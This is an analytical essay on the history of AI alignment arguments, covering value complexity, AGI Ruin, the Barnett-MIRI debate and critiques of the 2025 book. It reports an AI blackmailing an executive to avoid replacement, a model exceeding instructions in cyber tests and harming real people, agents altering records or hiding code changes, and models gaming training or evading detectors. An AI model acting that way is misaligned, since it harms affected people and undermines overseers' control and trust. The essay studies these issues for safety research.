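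In "The Value Learning Problem" (2016), Soares discussed systems that would learn what to value from labelled examples and consult people when the examples left them unsure. If such a system were shown a molecular smiley face, it would detect that two different rules fitted its training pictures and ask which one people meant. This directly answers *Magical Categories*, provided the system has an incentive to ask and the person can judge.

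In his article on complexity of value, Yudkowsky argued that we should expect values to be harder to learn than facts. Reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple explanations and update on evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit trees could later work out how the planets move because the same core works for both. He thought values have no such core, but conceded that nobody could establish this for certain without first settling what makes a value correct.

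Most of this work was about finding a good description of human values, or a learner that could produce one. Whether a trained system would then pursue the values described is a separate question, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues named inner alignment in 2019. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* defines it as the problem of aiming an AI robustly at any objective. According to the same post, some researchers think value learning had already solved the problem of choosing the objective, at least in theory.

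Invented numbers can illustrate how the change of subject affected the argument. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the builders specify a good goal, and a 1 percent chance that training gives the AI whatever goal they specified. The chance of both is 0.01 percent. Solving specification completely raises the chance of success only to 1 percent, so a person who thinks training almost never installs the intended goal stays almost as pessimistic. If training works half the time, the same solution raises the chance of success from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

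### What "AGI Ruin" kept and dropped

Yudkowsky had become far more pessimistic by June 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points that he called a poorly organized set of rants. Before the list, he writes that he would accept a powerful, useful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He isn't asking for a proof of safety or an AI with exact human values.

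Yudkowsky thinks the alignment problem can be solved. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He had told Karnofsky much the same in 2012. By 2022, he expected that nobody would find the solution in time.

The first seven rows of the table are the claims from the early essays, and the rest came later or had played a smaller part:

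| Claim | Items in *AGI Ruin* | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Values are complex | 24 | Changed: it now rules out only one of two approaches |
| Intelligence does not bring good values | Preamble | Restated, as something readers should already accept |
| Examples do not convey concepts | 10–14, 18–20 | Changed: human ratings replace labelled pictures, and the dangerous cases come only after training |
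| Intelligence is optimization | 2, 8, 22, 28–30, 36 | Restated, with more on how ability carries over to new tasks |
| There is one attempt, and people are not fit for it | 3, 37–43 | Restated, and now the main source of danger |
| Progress will be sudden | 1, 15 | Changed: fast gains are likely, but need not come from an AI rewriting its own code |
| Value is fragile | None | Dropped |
| Rivals soon catch up, so a safe but weak AI is not enough | 4–7, 9 | New as a premise, though Legg had raised the race in 2008 |
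| Training for one goal produces another | 16, 17, 21 | New |
| A capable AI resists correction | 23, 24 | New |
| Nobody can read a network's thoughts | 25–27, 31–33 | New |
| Several AIs will not protect people from one another | 34, 35 | Expanded from the debate with Hanson |

MIRI later published a revised edition that opens with a short case for orthogonality and instrumental goals instead of assuming them.

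Item 24 reverses the advice of 2013, which was to deal with complex values through indirect normativity. Yudkowsky now thinks that what an AI would have to learn is too weird and complicated to teach on a first try. The alternative is a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off even though its goals are imperfect. He thinks corrigibility conflicts with capable planning, since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. An AI told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is switched off. He compares making an AI corrigible to training a system that is good at arithmetic to answer 555 for 222 + 222. The system might learn the exception, but he expects the exception to fail on problems far from the training examples.

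MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for a corrigible agent. That is weak evidence that no trained system could be corrigible, because few researchers worked on the problem and many people accept correction without following any formula.

The premise about rivals makes the task harder. Yudkowsky expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group. A safe AI is then useful only if it can perform a "pivotal act" that stops all of them. His example is destroying every GPU, the kind of chip most AI runs on, though he says he wouldn't really recommend it. So the AI has to be strong enough to overpower everyone and still not kill them. If governments could stop the rivals, a weaker AI might be enough.

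### Evolution as a forecast

The most important addition concerns training. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far a network's output is from what they wanted. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes tiny changes to the network's internal numbers to improve the score. But the score measures only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training, as in the CoinRun experiment.

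Training removes wrong beliefs more easily than bad goals. A robot that is wrong about how doors open will walk into them, and its score will fall. A robot that wants approval and doesn't care about helping can get a perfect score as long as helping wins approval. Yudkowsky concludes that abilities will carry over to new situations further than good goals will. The contrast is real, and it means that training can't correct a bad goal that never affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a goal.

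He relies on human evolution for that. In 2007 he had used it to explain why people have many desires, and in 2022 he used it as a forecast. Natural selection produced a general intelligence that uses contraception, so he expects gradient descent to produce one that doesn't want what it was trained for. Humans also diverged late from what natural selection favored. By his reckoning, they began farming 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and at that point they were still acting in ways that spread their genes. An AI could likewise behave well through most of its development.

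Critics point out that training isn't much like natural selection. Evolution could shape a brain only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts the network's connections directly. Developers can also look at what they have made, test it and change the training. That makes selective breeding a closer comparison, and breeders who wanted friendly dogs mostly got them. (No breeder has had to find out what a dog would do with far more intelligence than its owner.)

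Yudkowsky expected objections like these and replied that human evolution is the only case anyone has seen of an optimizer producing a general intelligence. But one case can't support much confidence. The rule he used in 2008 for drawing balls from a barrel would give a 2 in 3 chance of failure on the next try after one failure in one try. He says there are also deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result, and the case for near-certainty has to rest mostly on those.

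### Thoughts that nobody can read

A bad goal that doesn't show in an AI's behaviour might still be detectable inside the machine. People could read Deep Blue's scoring function because engineers had written it. A large network is a huge set of numbers that nobody wrote, and Yudkowsky says we have no idea what goes on in it. He doubts that better tools would be enough, because catching a medium-strength AI planning murder doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger AI that won't plan it. And if developers train a network against a detector for bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

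He then says a network's thoughts are very likely "utterly alien". This doesn't follow from our being unable to read them. If nobody knows what goals a network has, they could be strange or fairly ordinary. Being unable to read the network makes a bad goal harder to find, which makes the evolutionary forecast more worrying if it is right, but it adds little to the chance that the goal is bad.

### The book and its supplement

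*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, was written for a general audience, unlike *AGI Ruin*, which assumed that readers knew the vocabulary. In the announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares hoped that public figures would start discussing the danger openly rather than in hushed tones. The strategy had also changed. The 2013 plan was to finish before careless projects did, *AGI Ruin* called in 2022 for an AI that could stop those projects, and the book calls on governments to stop every project.

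Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the whole core argument, and that the long online supplement deals with questions and background. The fourth chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For", and *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the questions it covers, including why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things and how gradient descent differs from natural selection. The fifth chapter opens with aliens, plainly a version of the Pebblesorters, who believe that a correct nest holds a prime number of stones.

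The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a better argument for orthogonality than the 2008 count of trillion-bit minds. In "Orthogonality", Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who makes tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. They argue that another mind could use the same reasoning to make cubes for no further purpose. They say explicitly that this doesn't show which goals are easy to build, and refer readers to the fourth chapter, where they argue that the only goals training makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended. This gets them from which minds are possible to which are likely, but only if they are right about training.

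*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also returns to the fragility of value. It argues that partly human values aren't enough, reusing the 2009 example of an AI that lacks only the human dislike of repetition. It presents this example as implausible, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could almost surely stop the AI before they had finished the job.

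They also discuss an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on giving people what they want. Such an AI might preserve people but edit them to suit itself, impose the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them. These possibilities are good reasons to doubt that a little caring would produce a wonderful future, but they are weaker support for the book's title, since people survive in several of them. By the standard of *AGI Ruin*, any survivors would count as success. Yudkowsky and Soares call these futures examples, not predictions, and don't expect an AI to care even this much.

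In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith reconstructs the book's argument in three steps: training gives an AI strange, alien drives; the world it would most like contains almost nothing that people value; and a superintelligence could bring that world about. The second step resembles the 2009 claim that value is fragile, but it is easier to accept because it concerns drives far from human ones, not a nearly perfect copy of human values with one part missing. Carlsmith doubts the first step most.

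In a note to the page on caring, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has to list every human desire and give each one a weight. In theory, developers could give an AI the single goal of doing what people mean, so loading all human values is no harder than loading that one goal. But they think this avoids only the problem of having so many preferences to get right. Even if human values were simple, developers would still have to train the goal into a network, keep it there as the AI changed itself, and keep the AI willing to accept corrections. Yudkowsky had already argued in item 16 of *AGI Ruin* that training hard on even a very simple goal doesn't produce a system with that goal.

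## 2023 to 2026: Do models that grasp human values weaken the argument?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when they had worded a request badly. Some readers of the early essays saw it as a fairly safe genie and thought MIRI should now expect alignment to be easier. MIRI's staff usually answered that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. That October, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this answer left something out.

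### A function that people can consult

An AI understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of. But people may not be able to use its predictions, because the AI might lie or stay silent. Value specification requires a function that people can consult, which takes an outcome and returns roughly the verdict a person would give. Someone would still have to build an AI that pursues the outcomes this function rates highly.

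Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected the problem to be getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. But he claims that MIRI also thought a function capturing those values would be hard to produce, and that GPT-4 came close to supplying one. He judges such a function against the judgement of an ordinary person. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model about almost any outcome, in pictures as well as words, and use its answers as the function. He thought this should make MIRI somewhat more optimistic. He didn't say that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy, and in the comments he called inner alignment the hard part.

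One commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* offered a summary that Barnett called reasonably accurate. If human values are complex, an AI is very unlikely to acquire them by luck. But a programmer can now refer to them in a single line of code that asks GPT what is good. The values are still complex, but the reference is short, just as a short web address can point to a long page.

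Bensinger replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. That reference is short too, and nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Another commenter called this a bad analogy, because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and couldn't take in the background to each decision. A language model, they said, could be built into the AI and follow every step. That difference is real, but it only makes the model easier to consult, and doesn't make its answers right or make the AI act on them.

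### Caring, strong optimization and two meanings of "values"

Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but they were never the main obstacle. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because builders have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, using methods that are unreliable even for something simple.

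Barnett answered that he had never said understanding would be hard, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be arguing with a stock character. He was right about much of Yudkowsky's reply. But Yudkowsky's point about preferences does apply to Barnett's argument, because a function that people can consult isn't yet something the AI wants.

Later in the discussion, Yudkowsky explained how recent progress had changed his mind. He considered the success of deep learning very bad news, because nobody can see how the networks work. Language models were slightly good news, because an AI might do its central thinking in ordinary sentences that people could read. He still wouldn't put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of the galaxy. He would rather give an AI goals such as corrigibility or having little impact on the world, which he thought were missing from the training text because humans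 don't have them. Someone pointed out that humans do write about them, for instance when they discuss following instructions. That seems right, since a reader can learn about a goal from people who don't hold it.

Soares's main objection was about strong optimization. A model may know that you should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but he thought the hard part of value specification was finding concepts "robustly worth optimizing for", which would still produce good outcomes when a superintelligence pursued them as far as it could. He estimated that the whole task of choosing a goal was less than a fifth of the alignment problem.

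Barnett asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that humans could manage and models couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what a superintelligence should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like indirect normativity, the idea of having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this was only a tangential test of the relevant ability. It seems to test mostly originality, and very few humans had thought of the idea by 1991 either.

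A model that judges outcomes well enough for a person to use might still be dangerous if a superintelligence optimized for its scores. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model rates one outcome in a billion far too highly and judges the rest well. Someone who uses it to choose among 1,000 ordinary plans has about a one in a million chance of encountering such an error. An AI that searches a trillion plans for the highest score will encounter about 1,000 such errors and will probably choose one of those plans.

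In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith suggests that AIs with strange motives might be safe. He compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar pictures. He would still consider it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power, and would want to move on from that situation quickly. Safety also depends heavily on how the AI uses its judgement. If it only rules out plans that look bad, it has much less reason to search for errors in that judgement than if it looks for the plan with the highest possible score.

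One reader thought Barnett and MIRI meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked, while MIRI meant what people would endorse after learning more and thinking for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could report the first kind fairly well, but working out the second might take new moral ideas, which the reader thought would be as hard to reach as scientific discoveries.

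The distinction explains much of the confusion, but the case for doom doesn't need the more demanding sense. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky asked only for an AI that doesn't kill nearly everyone, and people already object to such killing without centuries of reflection. An AI that kept firmly to present-day morality might waste much of the future, but it wouldn't exterminate humanity.

### What the old texts treated as hard

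Barnett's historical claim depends on what Yudkowsky and MIRI had published, and the passages don't all point the same way.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anything. The wish fails because the user can't write down a good enough future function. Barnett quotes the passage about a finite message that would generate all the judgments "you would make", and reads it as saying that the wish had to contain an ordinary person's judgments, not an idealized person's.

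In a note added at the top of the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky also points out that the essay's example isn't an AI. Barnett replied in the comments that he had never read the essay as a claim about understanding. He asked why the complexity of values would matter to the larger argument unless it made them harder to get into an AI. He argued that a usable function would remove much of that difficulty, since the AI would only have to care about the function.

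Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's preferences. The function has to take a physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and the AI may discover that drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button works just as well. He added that even a perfect function wouldn't reduce the complexity of what has to go into the AI. Barnett was more hopeful that people could stay in control of the button, because judging a plan is usually easier than producing one and simpler tools could help them judge. Yudkowsky is right in his note that the essay contains no prediction about what AIs will fail to understand. But the user in the essay plainly struggles to specify a goal, so the essay supports Barnett's reading too.

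A sentence in *Magical Categories* supports Barnett more directly. Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of a category such as "good". He added that training data can't settle all the borderline cases, and that people would have to argue about morality to work them out. So in 2008 he did treat conveying the goal as the main problem, but the goal he had in mind went beyond people's present opinions.

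A remark from 2010 is weaker evidence. Someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said. Barnett thought the remark gave some support to one critic's argument that Yudkowsky expected AIs to grasp human concepts only just before they became superintelligent, if not later. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected models as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 to arrive so early, but he denied that they had ever seen language as a major part of the alignment problem. The remark was about how soon AIs that understood English would be able to control the Earth's destiny, but it could still help to explain why MIRI thought a value function would be hard to get. If only a superintelligence could read English well, people would have no safe system to consult while they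 were building one.

Barnett's best evidence from Yudkowsky is the article on complexity of value on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment in the 2010s. According to the article, building a nice AI is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify", not because AIs naturally want to be nasty. This is difficult to read as a claim only about getting an AI to care about human values. Barnett also relied on another Arbital page, on "value identification". Bensinger objected that this page was a three-sentence stub, that it didn't make clear whether the valuable outcomes had to be pinpointed in the AI's beliefs or in its goals, and that the term didn't appear on MIRI's own website. This is a good objection to the stub, but it doesn't affect the article on complexity.

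Another Arbital page describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the true value of everything in it. The page adds that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for learning such a function had survived criticism. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett offered two readings. Either Yudkowsky wanted something far better than human judgement, or he thought that even a function of human quality was out of reach. The page's wording favours the first reading, and GPT-4 couldn't judge a universe described atom by atom. But Yudkowsky also discussed a more modest AI that would do one task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. He thought such a task might be simpler to describe than all of human value but still difficult, so, as Barnett says, he considered the lower standard hard too.

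Soares's own paper, *The Value Learning Problem*, has passages that support each side of his disagreement with Barnett. The abstract of an early version warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". The abstract Soares quoted back to Barnett instead warns that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. The paper also says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and Barnett thinks GPT-4 can do something close to this.

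In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He thought most of the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and correctly connecting the AI to the result. Bensinger explained that the broom was meant to show how hard it is to define even a small task so that a powerful system can maximize it without doing serious harm, not that an AI might misunderstand the word "fill". This reading is sensible, but it also describes a problem of specification. Bensinger accepted in retrospect that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment.

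Barnett is therefore right that MIRI treated both problems as hard. The genie in Bensinger's 2013 essay also goes wrong by too faithfully pursuing what its programmers wrote. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger are right that they never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and that getting it to care about them was always part of the problem. Their later view that choosing the goal was less than a fifth of the difficulty is harder to find in these texts, and a reader of the 2017 talk wouldn't have guessed it.

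### Stating values, acting on them and keeping to them

Barnett himself thought it mattered far more whether MIRI's present arguments were right. One reader argued that Barnett's post deals with only part of one item in "AGI Ruin", and that the other 42 and a half would still be enough to kill everyone.

By 2025 there was little doubt that models could state what people value. In "AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise" (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had people compare GPT-4o's answers to ethical dilemmas with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Participants rated the model's answers as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But these ratings measure approval, and a system trained on human approval should do well on them whether or not its advice is wise.

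Some people doubt that a system's good answers reveal anything about its goals. A commenter under Barnett's post imagined a computer powerful enough to predict text by simulating the physics of whole universes. It would answer moral questions as well as GPT-4 does, but it would contain only particles, with no separate concept of human values for anyone to turn into a goal. The example shows that good answers don't require such a concept, but it is weak evidence about real networks, which are far too small to simulate universes and must represent what people care about more compactly. The commenter agreed that looking inside networks could provide relevant evidence.

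Models also act on human values in most ordinary use. A year later, Barnett thought this was the clearest way to put his point. Around 2015, many people on LessWrong imagined that an AI would pursue any goal it was given to a literal extreme, but today's models usually do what the user had in mind. When MIRI's defenders said that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences, another commenter asked how they could know that it didn't also have them.

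Developers now encourage this behaviour partly with written constitutions, which describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. Developers can have a model compare possible answers with the constitution, or revise them to fit it, and then train on the results. Anthropic began in 2022 with a short list of principles. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 has more than 20,000 words and gives reasons for most of its guidance.

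The document is only about 120 kilobytes of text, far less than the 100 megabytes to a terabyte that Roger Dearnaley estimated for human values. It can be so short because the model has already learned from human writing what words such as "honest" and "cruel" mean. In 2008 nobody could have given a machine its goals this way, because no machine could have understood such a document. But describing good conduct doesn't guarantee it, and models trained to be helpful still sometimes cheat on their tasks.

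Holding to a value in an unfamiliar situation is harder. In 2025 researchers showed nine widely used models examples of a person's choices in which a deeper value always went with some superficial feature. For instance, the person might always choose the option that avoided harm, which was also the one in formal language. The models then had to predict the person's choices when the value and the feature favored different options. They followed the superficial feature more often than the value. Larger models weren't reliably better, and telling the models to follow the deeper value helped, but they still did worse than chance. The study tested whether models could infer someone else's values from examples, so it doesn't show that the models' own values are shallow. It does show that a system can know a great deal about morality and still draw the wrong lesson from a set of choices, much as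 Yudkowsky feared in *Magical Categories*.

Training can give a model a reason to act against its own values. A model might have to choose between the answer it believes is right and the one it thinks its trainers expect. It might reason that the expected answer will score well, so training won't change its values and it will remain honest. To preserve its honesty, it would then be giving an answer it didn't believe. A model with a bad goal could protect that goal by the same reasoning.

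Such a model would complicate both sides' arguments. It would treat honesty as worth preserving, which is more than you would expect from a system that merely knows what people value. But it could score well for reasons its trainers didn't intend, so its score would be weaker evidence about its goals. Its written reasoning might not settle the matter, because that reasoning may not be what determined its answer.

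Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 50 percent chance of having good values, a 40 percent chance of having only shallow ones, and a 10 percent chance of having a bad goal that it is protecting. A model with good values or a protected bad goal passes each test 99 percent of the time, while one with shallow values passes 60 percent of the time. After ten passes in a row, the chance of shallow values has fallen below 1 percent and the chance of good values has risen to about 83 percent. But good values are still only five times as likely as a protected bad goal, as they were before the tests, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't change that ratio.

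### What is left of the complexity premise

The premise has held up well as a reason goals can't be written by hand. Nobody has produced a short formula for what people value, and developers no longer try. Language models haven't shown that human values are simple. One reader estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times the size of the human genome, so it has plenty of room for values as complex as those *Thou Art Godshatter* describes. Barnett thinks little now follows from the premise except that an AI has to learn values instead of having them programmed in.

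Bensinger thinks complexity still makes learned goals harder to instil, because failed predictions push an AI to correct its beliefs, but nothing similar pushes an AI with half of human values to acquire the rest. A commenter answered that training can provide that push. If a model learns never to lie, for example, its trainers can penalise it for telling murderers where their victims are hiding. But training can refine a goal this way only in cases that the trainers think of and can judge.

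Another commenter thought that the complexity of human values should be measured relative to rival goals, not in absolute terms. Suppose an AI's concepts make it possible to specify the intended goal in 30 bits and a bad rival in 20, and that the probability of training producing each goal is proportional to 2^(−bits). The rival is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. A more capable AI with better concepts might need only 15 bits for the intended goal and 5 for the rival. Both goals are now simpler to specify, but the odds are the same. For training to favour the intended goal, that goal has to become simpler than its rivals, and a model's skill at answering moral questions doesn't show whether it has.

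The pessimistic conclusion may not depend on the complexity of human values. If training chose goals more or less at random, even a goal that took only 100 bits to specify would have about one chance in 2^100 of being chosen. If training could install any goal the developers wanted, they could install a complex one as long as the AI already had the right concept. Complexity matters in cases between these extremes. Developers who could reliably control 50 bits of an AI's goal could give it a 40-bit goal but not a million-bit one. If 40 bits are enough to pick out "what people value" from the concepts the AI already has, complexity is no obstacle for these developers either.

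Developers would still have to pick out the model's concept of human values rather than a similar one, such as "what people say they approve of". This is the old problem of ambiguous examples, and it would remain even if human values were quite simple.

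## 2022 to 2026: Is there still only one chance?

Developers usually discover that a model has learned the wrong goal when it does something wrong, and then they fix it. Yudkowsky accepts that this works on weak systems. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that it stops working once a mistake would kill everyone who could correct it.

He calls this point the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. An AI that could create a smarter successor without permission would count, even if nobody built it for a dangerous purpose. In MIRI's edition of the list, he imagines that people could go back four years and try again whenever an AI destroyed the galaxies. He thinks they would know within a hundred years which ideas worked.

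The 2008 essays already contained the core of this argument. The later version adds a deadline, because rival groups would soon catch up. Yudkowsky thinks either constraint alone would threaten humanity, whether it had a single attempt with unlimited time or a deadline with unlimited safe attempts.

He also explains why practice on weaker systems might not be enough. Developers can't let an AI kill people and then train it not to, so they have to train it while it is harmless and rely on its good behaviour carrying over. But a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, so patched problems may return and new ones may appear. For example, an AI might see for the first time that it could succeed in getting rid of its programmers.

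Yudkowsky expects some problems, such as deliberate deception, only in fairly capable systems. He says that if we know nothing else about the order in which problems appear, we should guess that deception comes about halfway through, so around half of the problems will first appear after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 fatal problems and 10 of them appear too late for anyone to observe safely. If developers have an independent 90 percent chance of foreseeing and solving each of those 10, they have about a 35 percent chance of solving them all. At 99 percent each, that rises to about 90 percent. Their chances would also be much better if one idea solved several problems at once.

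### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, gave the best-known reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he disagrees that they can't learn much about it beforehand. He complains that Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as one. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding networks that they haven't yet been able to meet. Christiano therefore expects ordinary research, with its experiments and failures, to make a lot of progress.

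He also doubts that training will involve a single large jump from safe conditions to dangerous ones, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it can overpower people. By the time it doubles the pace of AI research, he thinks, it will also be able to greatly speed up safety work.

His answer to the argument about deception is especially good. Researchers can try to produce deception in weaker systems and study it there. If they never solve it, they lose anyway, and if they do, they can then observe the problems it was hiding. So those hidden problems add less to the danger than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But this assumes that researchers can tell when they have solved deception, and a system that deceives them well could make them think they had.

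Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team rated every item on Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They published some of their comments without names:

| Item in *AGI Ruin* | What the commenters thought |
|---|---|
| 3: People must get alignment right on the first critical try | All four mostly agreed, but two called the claim misleading and cited Christiano |
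| 10: Good behaviour must carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones | One disagreed, asking why developers couldn't train for good behaviour in the dangerous conditions as well |
| 12: High intelligence is a drastic change of conditions | One mostly disagreed, because this depends on an unlikely sudden jump |
| 13: Many problems won't appear at safe levels of ability | One mostly agreed, one was unsure and one mostly disagreed |
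| 14: Some problems first appear only in dangerous situations | Two mostly agreed, but thought researchers could study similar cases safely |

One commenter said that item 3 is true by definition if "dangerous" just means that failure causes extinction. That seems right, since anyone who denies that there is a first critical try has to claim that no AI will ever be able to kill everyone, or that people will never run one. The real dispute is about how much the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one.

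The team also noticed that people often agreed with an item but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of the whole case. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that no particularly compelling argument shows that AI will end up with catastrophically different goals by default. He thinks the arguments make this plausible enough to justify a lot of work to prevent it.

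### Does gradual progress give people several chances?

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* returned to the same dispute in 2025. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier thought that slow and continuous progress would allow more than one attempt at the problem. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. He thought developers could test models in many different situations as the models improved. Lawfare's reviewer counted what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

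In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the book doesn't depend on a jump and that the AI in its story doesn't improve explosively. He thinks even progress that people call slow is fast enough to leave only one real chance, though with plenty of warnings beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when an AI couldn't take over if it tried, and After, when it could, and gradual progress still crosses that line. One defender of the book compared this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, testing the general's loyalty while he is weak may not show what he will do once he is strong.

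Gradual progress would help if badly behaved models revealed themselves early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five successive models would have a 1, 5, 20, 60 and 95 percent chance of taking over if they tried. If each one tried as soon as it existed, there would be about a 75 percent chance that the first three all failed, and people would have three very alarming failures to learn from. If every model waited until its chance was above 90 percent, the first attempt would come from the fifth model and would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding, even though abilities had grown at the same rate.

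Christiano argues that models will at least reveal their abilities. Developers constantly reward them for impressive work, so training selects against hiding those abilities. A model that does excellent work while hiding its goals doesn't face the same selection pressure.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to learn a lot from research on today's models, but far from enough. Their book is often misread as saying that such research is useless. MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident that it won't be enough, especially if AIs help with the research and people gain extra time. His question seems fair, because the distinction between Before and After explains why success isn't guaranteed but doesn't show how much of the knowledge gained Before will still apply After.

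Jeffrey Ladish, who also defended the book against Collier, said Yudkowsky had turned out to be quite wrong in expecting AI to pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's. This does seem to have changed the situation, because people now have some time with AIs that are clever enough to help with safety research but not yet strongly superhuman. Mowshowitz calls this period a major source of hope, though he expects it to last years, not decades.

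### Faults that developers found and reduced

In 2025 tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. The Jerusalem Post reports similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of the scenarios tested. Anthropic published the results, traced the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and changed its training. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online*, the company says newer models no longer behave like this.

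This is how learning by trial and error should work, and it happened while the stakes were fictional. But fixing one kind of misconduct didn't remove the others. Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a person to influence an evaluation.

More serious faults emerged in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded its instructions during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often gave invalid justifications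 for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar faults, though less prominently.

People then made repairs. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of the paused tests by October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic added a system that blocks some dangerous actions before a model can take them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

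Newer models also behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for attempts by four leading models to sabotage safety research and confirmed none.

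These cases support Christiano's view that a lot of trial and error is possible before the critical try. They also count against the idea that a faulty model will hide its fault until it can win. Claude models got into real outside systems in four other incidents, and Anthropic says they kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to conceal what they had done. But nothing suggests that these models had the goal of taking over, so their openness is weak evidence about how a model with that goal would behave.

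### Faults that people found late

Trial and error also requires people to notice their mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three of those four incidents. The search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

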